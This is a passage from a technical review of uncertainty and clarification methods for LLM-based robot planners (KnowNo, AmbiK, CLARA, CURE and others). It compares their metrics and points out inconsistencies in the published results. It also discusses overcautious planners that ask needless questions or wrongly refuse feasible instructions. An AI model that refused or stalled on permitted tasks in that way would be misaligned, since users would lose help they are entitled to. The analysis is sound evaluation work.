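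A further test used 200 clear instructions, so every question was unnecessary. KnowNo asked on 73 of them (36.5%), Retrieval-Q-CoT on 17 (8.5%) and introspective planning with direct prediction on 2 (1%). This is better evidence for introspective planning than the zero in the main table, because the other two methods asked many more unnecessary questions. The result for Prompt Set is unusable. All nine of its figures in this group of GPT-4 tests are identical to those given for GPT-3.5, so one row is probably a copy of the other.

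The exact set rate separates the methods more clearly than the over-ask rate. Direct prediction found exactly the valid options on 186 of the 200 tasks, Prompt Set on 147 and KnowNo on 75. Liang and colleagues write that Prompt Set improves on KnowNo's exact set rate by 19.5%, but the difference in their table is 36 percentage points. They report a difference of 19.5 points with GPT-3.5 on the original kitchen tasks (44.5% versus 25.0%), so the sentence is probably left over from an earlier draft.

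The most informative baseline is Retrieval-Q-CoT, because it also searches for similar examples and costs nearly as much to run ($8.90 versus $9.80 on the kitchen tasks, compared with $4.80 for KnowNo). The main difference is whether the model knew the valid answers when it wrote the stored reasoning. That knowledge apparently raised the number of exact sets from 163 to 186 and cut the overstep rate from 26.1% to 3.8%. The advantage was smaller on 100 tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions (84 exact sets versus 76), so some of the benefit probably comes from having seen very similar commands before.

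Adding conformal prediction makes introspective planning worse on every metric in the table except the help rate, which has no best value. One reason is that the threshold comes from a target success rate of 85%, while the model's own lists already succeeded 96.5% of the time. Another is that the method treats the options as mutually exclusive. If both Coke and Sprite are valid, the model has to divide its probability between them, and one can fall below the threshold. Liang and colleagues tried to correct this by asking the model, for each possible combination of options, whether it was the complete valid set. With five options there are 32 combinations, and the resulting prediction sets were too large to be an improvement.

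Direct prediction doesn't guarantee a success rate, so its rate could fall in a new home without warning. On these tests, though, a user would have been better off with it. It also did well on the safety-critical scenarios, where 6% of its sets contained an unsafe option, compared with 31% for Prompt Set. Adding chain of thought to Prompt Set raised its rate to 54%, so written reasoning evidently doesn't make a planner safer by itself.

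Caution can lower a planner's accuracy on tasks the robot could carry out. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) tests a navigation planner that can ask for clarification or reject an instruction. It planned 42.6% of feasible multi-step tasks correctly, compared with 80.3% for the best conventional planner. The paper attributes the difference to its planner's more conservative strategy. An over-ask rate for the same tasks would separate needless questions and refusals from planning mistakes, which accuracy alone combines.

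### AmbiK's metrics

AmbiK's tasks come in pairs, one clear and one ambiguous. In one pair, for example, the robot has to fill a food storage container with honey, and only the clear task specifies the glass container. Ivanova and colleagues therefore take a different approach, using the help rate and four other metrics.

The *intent coverage rate* is the share of required keywords that appear in the planner's set. The only keyword for the honey task is "glass", so a planner scores 100% whether it returns both containers or returns only the glass one without asking. Because the metric measures only the content of the set, it has to be combined with others to judge whether the robot was right to ask.

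The *correct help rate* is the share of tasks on which the robot chooses correctly between asking and acting. It should ask when a task depends on the user's preference, such as which container to use, and act without asking on clear, common-sense and safety tasks. Only about 21% of AmbiK tasks call for a question, so a robot that never asks would score about 79% overall. Because this average is misleading, Ivanova and colleagues report a separate rate for each task type.

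*Set-size correctness* compares the planner's set P with the correct set C:

SSC = |P ∩ C| / |P ∪ C|

Despite its name, this metric depends on which options are in the set as well as how many. For the soda request, a set containing Coke, Sprite and an apple would score 2/3, but would count as a failure under the exact set rate. AmbiK uses the metric only for preference tasks about objects.

*Ambiguity differentiation* is the share of pairs in which the ambiguous task gets a larger set than the clear task. The clear task's set must not be empty. Binary returns no set, so the planner must instead call the clear task certain and the ambiguous one uncertain. Comparing tasks within pairs avoids AUROC's problem with unrelated commands.

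The differentiation score pools all three types of ambiguous task, and it rewards questions that AmbiK's rules discourage. A perfect planner would return one option for both tasks in a common-sense pair and get no credit. If the test has the same mix of types as the whole dataset, that planner would score about 0.42. A planner that chose set sizes from one to four at random would score 0.38. A score near 0.4 could therefore come from either planner, and reporting how often the clear task got the larger set would help distinguish them.

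### LofreeCP

The AmbiK comparison includes LofreeCP ("logit-free conformal prediction"), a conformal method that needs no token probabilities. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *API Is Enough*. Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. Instead of using them, they sample the model's answer many times and use each answer's frequency in place of its probability. They calculate that estimating a probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes 9,604 samples, but conformal prediction needs only a ranking, so 20 or 30 samples can be enough.

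Frequencies from so few samples produce many ties, which LofreeCP breaks with two further terms:

N = −F + λ₁H − λ₂S

F is the answer's frequency. H is the entropy of all the sampled answers, scaled by the logarithm of the number of samples, and is higher when the answers vary more. S is the answer's similarity in meaning to the most frequent answer. An answer with a lower N is more plausible.

Suppose a planner answers the honey command ten times and chooses the glass container six times, the plastic container twice and a jar twice. H is about 0.41. With both weights λ at 0.1, the glass container scores −0.56, with no similarity term because it is the most frequent answer. If the plastic container's similarity to the glass container is 0.9 and the jar's is 0.5, they score −0.25 and −0.21. The plastic container's lower score ranks it slightly ahead of the jar, although the planner chose them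 equally often.

Su and colleagues tested LofreeCP on question answering, where it mostly produced smaller prediction sets than methods that use probabilities. They chose its two weights on a separate validation set. In AmbiK, Ivanova and colleagues were the first to apply LofreeCP to robot tasks, but they fixed both weights at 0.1 for every model, so their results don't show the method at its best.

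### Five methods on AmbiK

Ivanova and colleagues compared KnowNo, LAP (Mullen and Manocha's feasibility-weighted method), LofreeCP, Binary and No Help. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with 100 tasks for calibration, 800 for testing and a target success rate of 80%. The table gives the help rate and intent coverage for clear and preference tasks, followed by ambiguity differentiation for all pairs.

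| Method | Model | Help, clear | Help, preference | Coverage, clear | Coverage, preference | Differentiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | GPT-3.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| KnowNo | GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| KnowNo | Llama-2 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| KnowNo | Llama-3 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| LAP | GPT-3.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
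| LAP | GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| LAP | Llama-2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LAP | Llama-3 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| LofreeCP | GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| LofreeCP | GPT-4 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| LofreeCP | Llama-2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| LofreeCP | Llama-3 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Binary | GPT-3.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
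| Binary | GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Binary | Llama-2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Binary | Llama-3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.00 |

Most of the robots either never asked for help or always did. The others asked about clear and preference tasks at nearly the same rate, and LofreeCP with GPT-3.5 asked more often about the clear ones. LofreeCP with Llama-3 did best at telling them apart, but its help rate was only two percentage points higher for preference tasks. Set-size correctness was usually zero and always below 20%.

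Binary had the highest intent coverage in most comparisons, but the robot never asked for help with it. Its coverage comes from the single action generated for each task. Ivanova and colleagues take the high coverage as a sign that Binary may suit this purpose better than conformal prediction. It may be the better planner here, but it shows no ability to detect ambiguity.

They also conclude that a model's top choice is not enough, since No Help had a coverage of 0.00 with every model. This is hard to believe, because Binary also relies on one action and reached 0.69 with GPT-3.5, and No Help made the right plan for 62% of commands in KnowNo's kitchen. The zero probably comes from how the metric treats a method that returns no prediction set.

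The differentiation scores contradict the text of the paper. Ivanova and colleagues write that no method except LofreeCP reaches 10%, but KnowNo scores 0.27 with GPT-3.5 and 0.40 with Llama-3, and LAP and Binary also exceed 0.10 with some models. The version published at the ACL conference in 2025 contains the same sentence and the same scores.

The differentiation scores also conflict with the help rates. A conformal method differentiates a pair only if it returns at least two options for the ambiguous task, which AmbiK counts as asking for help. KnowNo with GPT-3.5 never did this, so its differentiation score should be zero. Half of the table's 16 rows have the same kind of contradiction. Perhaps the scores include pairs in which the clear task's set was empty, but the definition excludes such pairs, and including them could not explain Binary's results.

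### Weak methods or an unsuitable test

Ivanova and colleagues conclude that current methods handle ambiguity poorly. They suggest this is because the models, particularly GPT, give the top option a much higher probability than the rest, so only one option stays in the set. This kind of overconfidence is well known, and the nearly equal help rates are consistent with this explanation.

It is also possible that AmbiK suits these methods badly. Its plans and object lists are much longer than those in KnowNo's own tests. To check whether the plans were the problem, Ivanova and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-3.5 and showed it only the potentially ambiguous step. KnowNo's coverage of clear tasks fell from 0.36 to 0.29, so the earlier steps had helped slightly. The length of the plans is therefore probably not the main cause. (The same comparison gives LAP a coverage of 0.41 on clear tasks,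 although the main results give 0.02, which is another reason not to rank the methods by these numbers.)

AmbiK's debatable preference labels could explain part of the result for preferences, but not why coverage was also low on clear tasks, where the command names the container.

Conformal prediction should compensate for a weak model by asking more questions, so low coverage is surprising. On AmbiK, KnowNo with GPT-3.5 never asked and covered only 28% of the keywords on clear tasks, against a target of 80%. Keyword coverage is not quite the same as success, but Binary covered 69% with the same model. GPT-3.5 could therefore evidently write suitable actions, and KnowNo lost many of them at some stage.

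The published thresholds suggest how this might have happened. In Ren and colleagues' procedure, a nonconformity threshold of 1.00 keeps every option, so the robot always asks. AmbiK reports a KnowNo threshold of 1.00 for both GPT models, but the robot never asked with either. The threshold for Llama-3 is 0.17, which should keep only options with a probability of at least 0.83. At most one option can be that probable, yet the robot asked on about half of the tasks.

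The help rates make sense if each listed number is instead the lowest probability an option can have and still stay in the set. This may be only a difference in notation, or the software may have applied the threshold the wrong way round. Either way, an option from the GPT models needed a probability of almost exactly 1 to stay in the set, so many sets were probably empty. AmbiK's help rate doesn't count an empty set as a question, so a robot that should have asked for help would appear never to ask.

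The version of LAP also seems to differ from the original. LAP's score is a probability multiplied by a feasibility value between 0 and 1, so the threshold shouldn't exceed 1, but the listed thresholds range from 1.18 to 3.35.

Ivanova and colleagues also ran KnowNo with GPT-3.5 on the 300 kitchen tasks from the KnowNo study. Their text reports a success rate of 0.79 and a help rate of 0.80, but their appendix gives the help rate as 0.85. Ren and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.87 and a help rate of 0.86 with an earlier GPT-3.5 model. Ivanova and colleagues attribute their lower success rate to the change of model, but their target success rate was also lower, at 80% instead of 85%. The rerun almost exactly met its target, so their KnowNo procedure can work as intended on the data it was made for.

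On the same kitchen tasks, LAP succeeded 17% of the time and LofreeCP 14%, again with a target of 80%. Mullen and Manocha had reached a 70% success rate in the kitchen with GPT-4 while asking on 42% of commands. Results this far below the target also suggest a problem with the implementation or the scoring.

These problems make AmbiK's results poor evidence against KnowNo and LAP as methods. The similar help rates within each model are better evidence that the systems Ivanova and colleagues ran could not recognise a missing preference. That failure may itself depend heavily on the prompt and the tasks. Binary asked about 99% of the kitchen tasks and none of AmbiK's, so its "uncertain" label apparently depended little on the individual command. A fairer comparison would reuse AmbiK's pairs, count empty sets as questions, and report Liang and colleagues' over-ask and overstep rates for each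 type of task.

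## Telling infeasible commands from ambiguous ones

If a person says "bring me the cup" and there are three cups, the robot should ask which one. If there is no cup, it should say so. A high uncertainty score can stop the robot in both cases, but it can't be used to distinguish them, because it measures only how much the planner's output varies. In CLARA's household demonstrations, an ambiguous command and an infeasible one had almost the same score.

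A second, higher threshold would separate infeasible commands from ambiguous ones only if the infeasible ones reliably scored higher, and there is little reason to expect that. If the command asks for a cup and the room has none, a planner might vary between a mug, a glass and a bowl, which gives a high score, or choose the mug every time, which gives a score of zero. If the room has three cups, the planner might also vary its choice or always choose the first one on the list.

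Combining several scores into one doesn't solve the problem, as an example in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* shows. In the paper's navigation planner, GPT-5.4-mini gives each instruction three scores from 0 to 1. They cover ambiguity (a), "hallucination" (h), which means that the instruction mentions something missing from the map, and conflict (c), which means that the objects exist but not in that combination, like a refrigerator in a bedroom. The overall risk is

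R = 0.3a + 0.4h + 0.3c

The robot acts if R is at most 0.30, asks for clarification if R is between 0.30 and 0.70, and declines if R is higher. Suppose someone sends the robot to a piano and there isn't one. If the hallucination score is 0.9 and the other scores are zero, R is only 0.36, so the robot asks for clarification. To avoid this, the planner first compares each score with its own limit and declines whenever the hallucination score is above 0.80.

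### CLARA's two stages

In CLARA's first stage, Park and colleagues compare a command's uncertainty score with the 80th percentile of the scores for clear commands. The robot carries out any command that scores below that threshold.

In the second stage, the software asks the language model whether the command is feasible. It labels the command ambiguous if the reply contains the word "yes" and infeasible if it doesn't.

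If new commands resemble the calibration examples, the threshold flags about a fifth of the clear ones by design. Each of these gets a wrong label, because the feasibility check has no option to label a command as clear. The model also never checks the feasibility of commands whose uncertainty is below the threshold, so if the planner is confident in a wrong action for an impossible request, the robot tries it.

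Suppose CLARA receives 100 commands of each type, the threshold flags 80 of the ambiguous commands and 80 of the infeasible ones, and the model answers the feasibility question correctly nine times in ten.

| True type | Flagged | Labelled clear | Labelled ambiguous | Labelled infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 20 | 80 | 18 | 2 |
| Ambiguous | 80 | 20 | 72 | 8 |
| Infeasible | 80 | 20 | 8 | 72 |

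CLARA labels 224 of the 300 commands (75%) correctly. The robot acts on 40 commands that it should have queried or declined, and asks questions about 18 clear ones. Even a perfect feasibility check would raise accuracy only to 80%, because the first stage misclassifies 60 commands.

In the tabletop test with InstructGPT, CLARA asked questions about 27% of the clear commands and 72% of the ambiguous ones. It may ask needless questions about clear commands because the score has several chances to cross the threshold when a task has several actions.

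### Accuracy with three labels

Park and colleagues compare CLARA's labels with those of two other methods. *Inner Monologue*, a robot planner that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2022, relies on worked examples in the prompt, which the model is expected to follow when it gets new commands. In the cooking robot's version, the robot asks a question in one example, where a person is thirsty and there is both water and coffee, and refuses to wipe something in another.

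Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar designed *CLAM* to make language models ask for clarification of ambiguous questions. Park and colleagues use a zero-shot version, which asks the model directly whether a command is certain, ambiguous or infeasible, without any worked examples in the prompt.

The table gives the share of commands that each method labelled correctly.

| Test and model | Inner Monologue | CLAM, zero-shot | CLARA |
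|---|---|---|---|
| SaGC, InstructGPT | 0.513 | 0.532 | 0.710 |
| SaGC, GPT-3.5 | 0.480 | 0.376 | 0.556 |
| SaGC, LLaMA 7B | 0.368 | 0.362 | 0.447 |
| Handover, InstructGPT | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Handover, GPT-3.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

CLARA is the most accurate in every row. With InstructGPT on SaGC, it leads by 0.178, although the paper's text gives the gap as 0.158.

Infeasible commands are the largest group in SaGC, so a program that always answered "infeasible" would score about 0.367 on the full dataset. Inner Monologue and CLAM do no better than this when they use LLaMA, and CLAM with GPT-3.5 does barely better. CLARA with LLaMA beats the constant answer by 0.08 but still mislabels more than half of the commands.

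CLARA's best accuracy on SaGC, 0.710, implies that it mislabelled roughly a third of the ambiguous and infeasible commands. About a third of the dataset's commands are clear, and CLARA wrongly flagged a fifth of those, which lowers accuracy by only about 7 percentage points. If it had labelled all the other commands correctly, its accuracy would have been about 0.93.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to Inner Monologue. In the infeasible examples in its SaGC prompts, the robot recognises that it can't do the task but also asks a question to get more information. A model that copied them could easily confuse declining with asking. The infeasible example in the handover prompt has no such question, and there Inner Monologue with InstructGPT asked about none of the infeasible commands.

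The prompts in the tabletop test favoured Inner Monologue. The test counts "Stack all blocks" as ambiguous. Inner Monologue's prompt includes nearly the same command followed by a question, while CLARA's prompt includes it as something to do immediately. Even so, Inner Monologue with InstructGPT asked questions about 88% of both the clear and the ambiguous commands, so it was no more likely to ask when a command was ambiguous.

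Park and colleagues did not test the feasibility question without the uncertainty score, so their results don't show how much each stage contributes. They did train BERT, the small language model, on 500 labelled commands from SaGC, and its accuracy was 0.716, about the same as CLARA's. CLARA is more practical because it needs far fewer labels and can transfer to a new type of robot, where BERT's accuracy fell sharply.

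The handover test has only 18 commands, so CLARA's 0.89 means 16 correct labels, compared with 13 for Inner Monologue and 10 for CLAM. A lead of three commands could easily be chance. The test is still useful because the paper reports how often the robot asked about each type of command. With InstructGPT, CLARA asked about one of the six clear commands, five of the six ambiguous ones and none of the infeasible ones. Its two errors were therefore asking about a clear command and failing to ask about an ambiguous one, so it must have labelled all six infeasible commands correctly. With GPT-3.5, it asked about all six ambiguous commands, but also about two clear and two infeasible ones.

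### How the feasibility check fails

Most of the failures that Park and colleagues describe occur in the second stage. For example, the threshold correctly flagged a command telling the cooking robot to clean the kitchen after a meal, but the model answered "yes", apparently because of the cooking words, so CLARA labelled the command ambiguous.

The cleaning robot has two actions, "clean" and "wipe". When asked whether the robot could organize the desk, the model answered yes and gave the action "robot.organize(desk)". The robot has no such action, so the model's reason for answering yes was wrong, even if the label is debatable. A simple program could catch this mistake by checking the named action against the robot's list.

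The opposite mistake happened with "Give a massage in the kitchen", which is ambiguous for a massage robot because it doesn't specify who wants the massage. The model's answer was that giving a massage in the kitchen was not among the robot's actions, so CLARA labelled the command infeasible.

A single wrong "yes" can also lead to a wrong action. In one handover trial, a person asked for a coffee with a sleeve to be given to someone in a blue shirt, but there was no such coffee. The model replied "yes" on the condition that it got more information, and the software treated this as an unconditional yes. The robot then asked how to recognise the person in the blue shirt, although only one person was wearing one. When the user pointed this out, the uncertainty score fell to zero, even though the question had not addressed the missing coffee, and the robot picked up a Starbucks can.

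In another trial, the object detector missed a can of Red Bull, so the model classified the command as infeasible. This was reasonable given the list of objects it had received. Looking at the table again might have corrected the error, but a better feasibility question wouldn't have helped.

Commands that are only partly feasible caused fewer errors. CLARA with InstructGPT correctly labelled 87% of 216 commands such as "bake buns and repair the desk". However, these commands all count as infeasible, so a method that always answered "infeasible" would score 100%. The label is also too crude for a useful robot, which should presumably bake the buns and explain that it can't repair the desk.

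### What a single accuracy figure hides

A *confusion table*, like the one above for the 300 illustrative commands, counts how often a method gives each label to commands of each true type. *Per-class recall* is the share of each type that the method labels correctly. In the table above, it is 80% for clear commands and 72% for each of the other types.

Another method could match CLARA's accuracy of 224 out of 300 by correctly labeling 94 of the 100 clear commands, 35 of the ambiguous ones and 95 of the infeasible ones. If it treated 60 of the ambiguous commands as clear, its robot would guess far more often than CLARA's but rarely attempt anything impossible. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to choose between the two methods.

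Park and colleagues give neither per-class recall nor a confusion table for SaGC, so it is unclear whether CLARA's errors there were mostly needless questions, wrong refusals or attempts at impossible tasks. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding* reports recall but no confusion table for its benchmark, TRUST-NAV, which has 206 navigation instructions. The percentages correspond to the following numbers of correct decisions, all with GPT-5.4-mini except the nearest-object rule.

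| Planner | Valid (95) | Ambiguous (41) | Absent object (40) | Conflict (30) | All (206) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-object rule | 59 | 0 | 33 | 4 | 96 |
| Language model alone | 90 | 32 | 27 | 26 | 175 |
| Language model with map tools | 82 | 24 | 37 | 26 | 169 |
| Risk scores | 75 | 36 | 33 | 29 | 173 |

The planner with risk scores and the plain language model made almost the same number of correct decisions, but their mistakes were different. The planner with risk scores wrongly stopped on 20 valid instructions, compared with five for the plain model, though it made 13 more correct decisions on instructions the robot should have queried or declined. Always carrying out the instruction would give 95 correct decisions, one fewer than the nearest-object rule.

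Still, that rule, which looks for a matching type of object on the map and fails if there is none, did as well as the risk scores on absent objects. The language model with map tools did best, at 37 of 40. Checking the map therefore seems more useful for missing objects than asking a model to estimate the risk. A lookup can't resolve ambiguity, though, and the rule missed all 41 ambiguous instructions.

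The separate columns also help explain the risk-scoring planner's low planning accuracy. Of the 61 valid multi-step instructions, it wrongly stopped on 17, planned 26 correctly and planned 18 incorrectly. Caution therefore explains only about half of its failures, although the paper attributes the lower accuracy to the planner's conservative strategy.

A confusion table would also show what this planner did with the seven absent-object instructions it didn't decline. Recall counts asking about a piano that doesn't exist and driving to some other object as the same error, though the question wastes only a little time and driving to the wrong object could be worse.

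The limits printed in the paper may not be the ones used to produce these results. According to Derner, the experiment code let the robot act only if the overall risk was at most 0.1, not 0.30. Anyone who wants to reuse the planner should check which values they have.

### Newer ways to separate the types

*RAIDER* (2025) describes a language-model agent that uses tools to inspect the scene and reports ambiguity and "unfeasibility" as separate issues. Ambiguity means several objects match the request. An action is unfeasible if the robot can't carry it out "without further steps" because some condition isn't met. This includes problems the robot might solve itself, such as a closed fridge door. Such problems wouldn't make a command infeasible in SaGC.

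Other projects distinguish infeasible commands from ambiguous ones differently. Yeke and colleagues put missing objects in the same broad category as ambiguous ones, while in TRUST-NAV the robot is supposed to decline when an object is missing. In *OntoPlan*, the best response to an infeasible task is to ask for clarification or an alternative. This makes sense if the person wants strawberry yogurt and there is only blueberry, but the same response would count as an error in SaGC.

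*OntoPlan* sorts the responses to ten infeasible tasks into requests for clarification, plans for the wrong object or goal, plans that can't run, and failures to produce a plan. These categories are more informative than a success rate because they separate helpful questions from attempts at something else. The paper's planner most often asked for clarification. Two earlier planners, SayPlan and DELTA, had no way to ask in this test, so they could not receive the best result even if they detected the problem.

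In *Beyond Single Models*, Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025) had language models debate whether a command is ambiguous. One model, the leader, declares the command clear or proposes a clarifying question. Two other models agree or disagree and give reasons, and the leader revises its answer for up to five rounds. The commands are about coloured blocks and bowls, with vague numbers ("a few"), directions ("near") or descriptions ("crimson").

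The table shows the share of ambiguous commands that each model recognised alone and when leading a debate.

| Model | Alone | Leading a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.3% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.0% | 48.3% |

Debate helped the two weaker models but harmed Gemma, the strongest. No debate did better than Gemma alone, and each took 22 to 28 seconds on average. Gemma also took part in Mistral's debates, so some of Mistral's improvement may come from Gemma's answers. A developer with these three models would do better to use Gemma by itself.

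These percentages measure recall for ambiguous commands only. Davila and colleagues generated clear versions of every command but did not report how the models handled these, so a model that asked about everything would score 100%. Some labels also count unnecessary questions as correct. For example, "the crimson block" leaves little doubt about the colour if the only red blocks on the table are plain red. The test includes no infeasible commands, so it can't show whether debate helps a robot choose between asking and declining.

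The paper's results are also hard to reconcile. According to a separate table, debates led by Llama reached agreement 85% of the time, and 92% of those agreements were successful. That would be a success rate of at least 78%, about twice the 40.0% reported overall.

Derner's experiments give a better picture of current models, because they include clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe commands. The 441 household test commands come mostly from existing datasets, including preference tasks from AmbiK, but Derner wrote the infeasible ones with the help of an AI model. Each infeasible command asks for something the kitchen has, but in a flavour, material or other variety that it doesn't have. Each model classified each command ten times, and the combined vote was correct for 82% to 95% of the household commands, depending on the model and whether it used a reasoning step.

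One of Derner's baselines resembles CLARA's second stage without the uncertainty score. It prompts the model with three yes-or-no questions, on whether the command is unsafe, infeasible or ambiguous, in that order, and acts if every answer is no. On the household commands, its average penalty was 0.477, compared with 0.827 for a direct prompt to choose between executing, asking and refusing. With Gemma 4, the penalty fell from 0.628 without a reasoning step to 0.184 with one, about as good as Derner's full method with the same model. But in the two new robot settings, the three questions had a higher average penalty than the direct prompt (0.397 versus 0.308), so they are not a dependable replacement for the rest of the system.

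The main paper has no confusion table, but an important part of one can be worked out from its published penalties. Without reasoning, Gemma 4's votes were unanimously "clear" for 199 household commands, and 38 of those commands were not clear. The penalty for acting is 5 points if a command is ambiguous, 3 if it is infeasible and 20 if it is unsafe, and the penalty for asking also differs by type. The reported averages are consistent only with 36 of the 38 commands being ambiguous and two being infeasible.

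The same calculation for all six model configurations gives 108 wrong unanimous votes for "clear", 106 of them on ambiguous commands. The models rarely mistook a missing object for an available one, but they often overlooked a choice that was the person's to make. Some of these votes may be defensible, since AmbiK's preference labels are open to dispute. But Derner had already removed the pairs where the choice was between similar dishes or utensils, and agreed with 36 of the 40 remaining ambiguous labels checked blind.

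A reasoning step reduced these confident mistakes. Out of 87 ambiguous commands, the number unanimously called clear fell from 36 to 11 for Gemma 4 and from 31 to 8 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

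## Checking uncertainty against task outcomes

A robot told to "put the wine bottle on the rack" may knock the bottle over even if the command is clear. To test whether an uncertainty score predicts such failures, researchers have the robot attempt each task, in simulation or in the real world, and compare the score with the result.

### Ranking failures and estimating their chances

An uncertainty score can rank tasks by how likely they are to fail, which is enough to decide which ones a person should check. It can also give a probability of success that matches how often the robot succeeds. A score may do one of these well and the other badly.

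Suppose a robot attempts ten clear commands. It gives five of them a confidence of 0.95 and completes four, and it gives the other five a confidence of 0.85 and completes one. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the attempts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |success rate in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of attempts in the bin and N is the total. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.65, so the ECE is 0.40, which is very poor.

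AUROC for failure is the chance that a random failed attempt has a lower confidence than a random successful one, with ties counted as half. Of the 25 pairs of a failure and a success, the failure has the lower confidence in 16, the two tie in eight and the success has the lower confidence in one, so the AUROC is 0.80. Replacing confidences of 0.95 with 0.80 and 0.85 with 0.20 would reduce the ECE to zero without changing the AUROC. A robot that gave every task a confidence of 0.5 would also have an ECE of zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than guessing.

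The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. It reflects both qualities, and is 0.38 for the original confidences, 0.25 for the constant 0.5 and 0.16 for the corrected values.

Spearman's *rank correlation* compares two orderings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a task's two ranks and n is the number of tasks. Suppose four tasks succeed 90%, 70%, 40% and 10% of the time, and the robot's confidences are 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Only the first two tasks swap ranks, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. If the robot reports uncertainty instead of confidence, ρ changes sign.

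Matsnev found a similar combination of good ranking and bad calibration when GPT-5.1 stated its confidence at each step of a task. In the WebShop shopping simulation, the model's last stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.861 but an ECE of 0.484. Its average confidence was about 80%, but it completed only 32% of the tasks. The ranking was poor on REAL, a set of simulated websites, where the AUROC was 0.424.

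A high AUROC can also come from the number of steps in an attempt rather than from confidence. In the household simulation ALFWorld, multiplying the confidences from all the steps gave an AUROC of 0.909. When Matsnev replaced the confidences with random numbers, the AUROC was 0.916, and using 1 divided by the number of steps gave 0.957. This happens because failed attempts take more steps, and a product of numbers below 1 shrinks with every step. The printed formula is a geometric mean, which would remove most of this effect, but the reported errors fit a plain product. The total number of steps is known only when the attempt ends, which is too late to stop the robot.

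### CURE

Yin and colleagues designed their method, CURE, to predict outcomes. It feeds the command, the scene and the finished plan into an 8-billion-parameter language model and uses the model's internal activations at the last token as a numerical description of the task. Small neural networks then estimate three quantities from this description.

The first is unfamiliarity, which CURE estimates by *random network distillation*. One network has fixed random weights, and a second is trained to reproduce its outputs on a set of known tasks. The second network isn't trained on unusual tasks, so its outputs there tend to be further from the first network's. The distance between the two outputs is the unfamiliarity score.

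The other two quantities are the chance that the command is ambiguous and the chance that the plan will succeed. A network learns to estimate both from examples with known labels and outcomes, but it learns about success only from clear commands. This keeps failures caused by a wrong guess about the person's wishes from being treated as evidence that a movement is difficult. In a slower version, a language model also lists every object and location that fits the command, and the command counts as ambiguous if the list has more than one of either.

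CURE combines the estimates as follows:

U = 1 − (1 − 0.6A)p + 30D

A is the ambiguity estimate, p the expected success and D the unfamiliarity. Suppose D is 0.002. A clear command with a 90% chance of success scores 0.16. The same command would score 0.70 if it were certainly ambiguous, and 0.66 if it were clear but had only a 40% chance of success. The robot should ask a question when the command is ambiguous and find a better plan when success is unlikely, so it needs the separate estimates as well as the total.

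CURE was tested on KnowNo's kitchen and tabletop tasks. The reported significance levels imply about 300 tasks in each test. KnowNo's confidence was taken to be the probability of its top option. The tests also included introspective planning and several ways of asking the model for its confidence, such as after written reasoning, for each step, or in a separate conversation.

Their main metric, SR-HR-AUC, assumes that a person takes over the most uncertain tasks first and always succeeds. It measures how much faster the overall success rate rises than if the person took over tasks at random. A random uncertainty score gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1.

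| Method | Kitchen, ρ | Kitchen, SR-HR-AUC | Tabletop, ρ | Tabletop, SR-HR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introspective planning | 0.030 | 0.005 | – | – |
| Stated confidence (five versions) | 0.111–0.254 | 0.120–0.297 | 0.155–0.328 | 0.146–0.320 |
| KnowNo | 0.336 | 0.395 | 0.302 | 0.351 |
| Ambiguity question alone | 0.433 | 0.371 | – | – |
| CURE without unfamiliarity | 0.417 | 0.483 | 0.610 | 0.703 |
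| CURE | 0.454 | 0.534 | 0.635 | 0.732 |
| CURE with ambiguity question | 0.466 | 0.547 | – | – |

SR-HR-AUC and ρ are not independent evidence. When each task either succeeds or fails, SR-HR-AUC equals twice the AUROC for failure minus 1, and ρ is close to a fixed multiple of SR-HR-AUC unless many scores tie. On the tabletop, Yin and colleagues report a 108% improvement over KnowNo, which corresponds to an increase in AUROC from 0.68 to 0.87, still a large difference. In the kitchen, the best version of CURE has an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.70 for KnowNo. Unfamiliarity adds only 0.01 to 0.03 to CURE's AUROC in either test.

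CURE also has an advantage over the baselines because its networks learn from examples of which plans succeeded. The researchers chose the weights 0.6 and 30 based on results in the kitchen environment, so the kitchen scores may be somewhat inflated. They acknowledge that CURE needs new training for each set of tasks and that its scores are not calibrated to actual success rates.

It is also unclear how well CURE detects failures on clear commands. Ivanova and colleagues count more than half of the kitchen tasks as ambiguous, and a robot that guesses what the person wants will often fail them. The ambiguity question alone did nearly as well as KnowNo on one metric and better on the other. Separate results for the clear commands would show how well CURE detects the robot's other failures.

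### Checking each step afterwards

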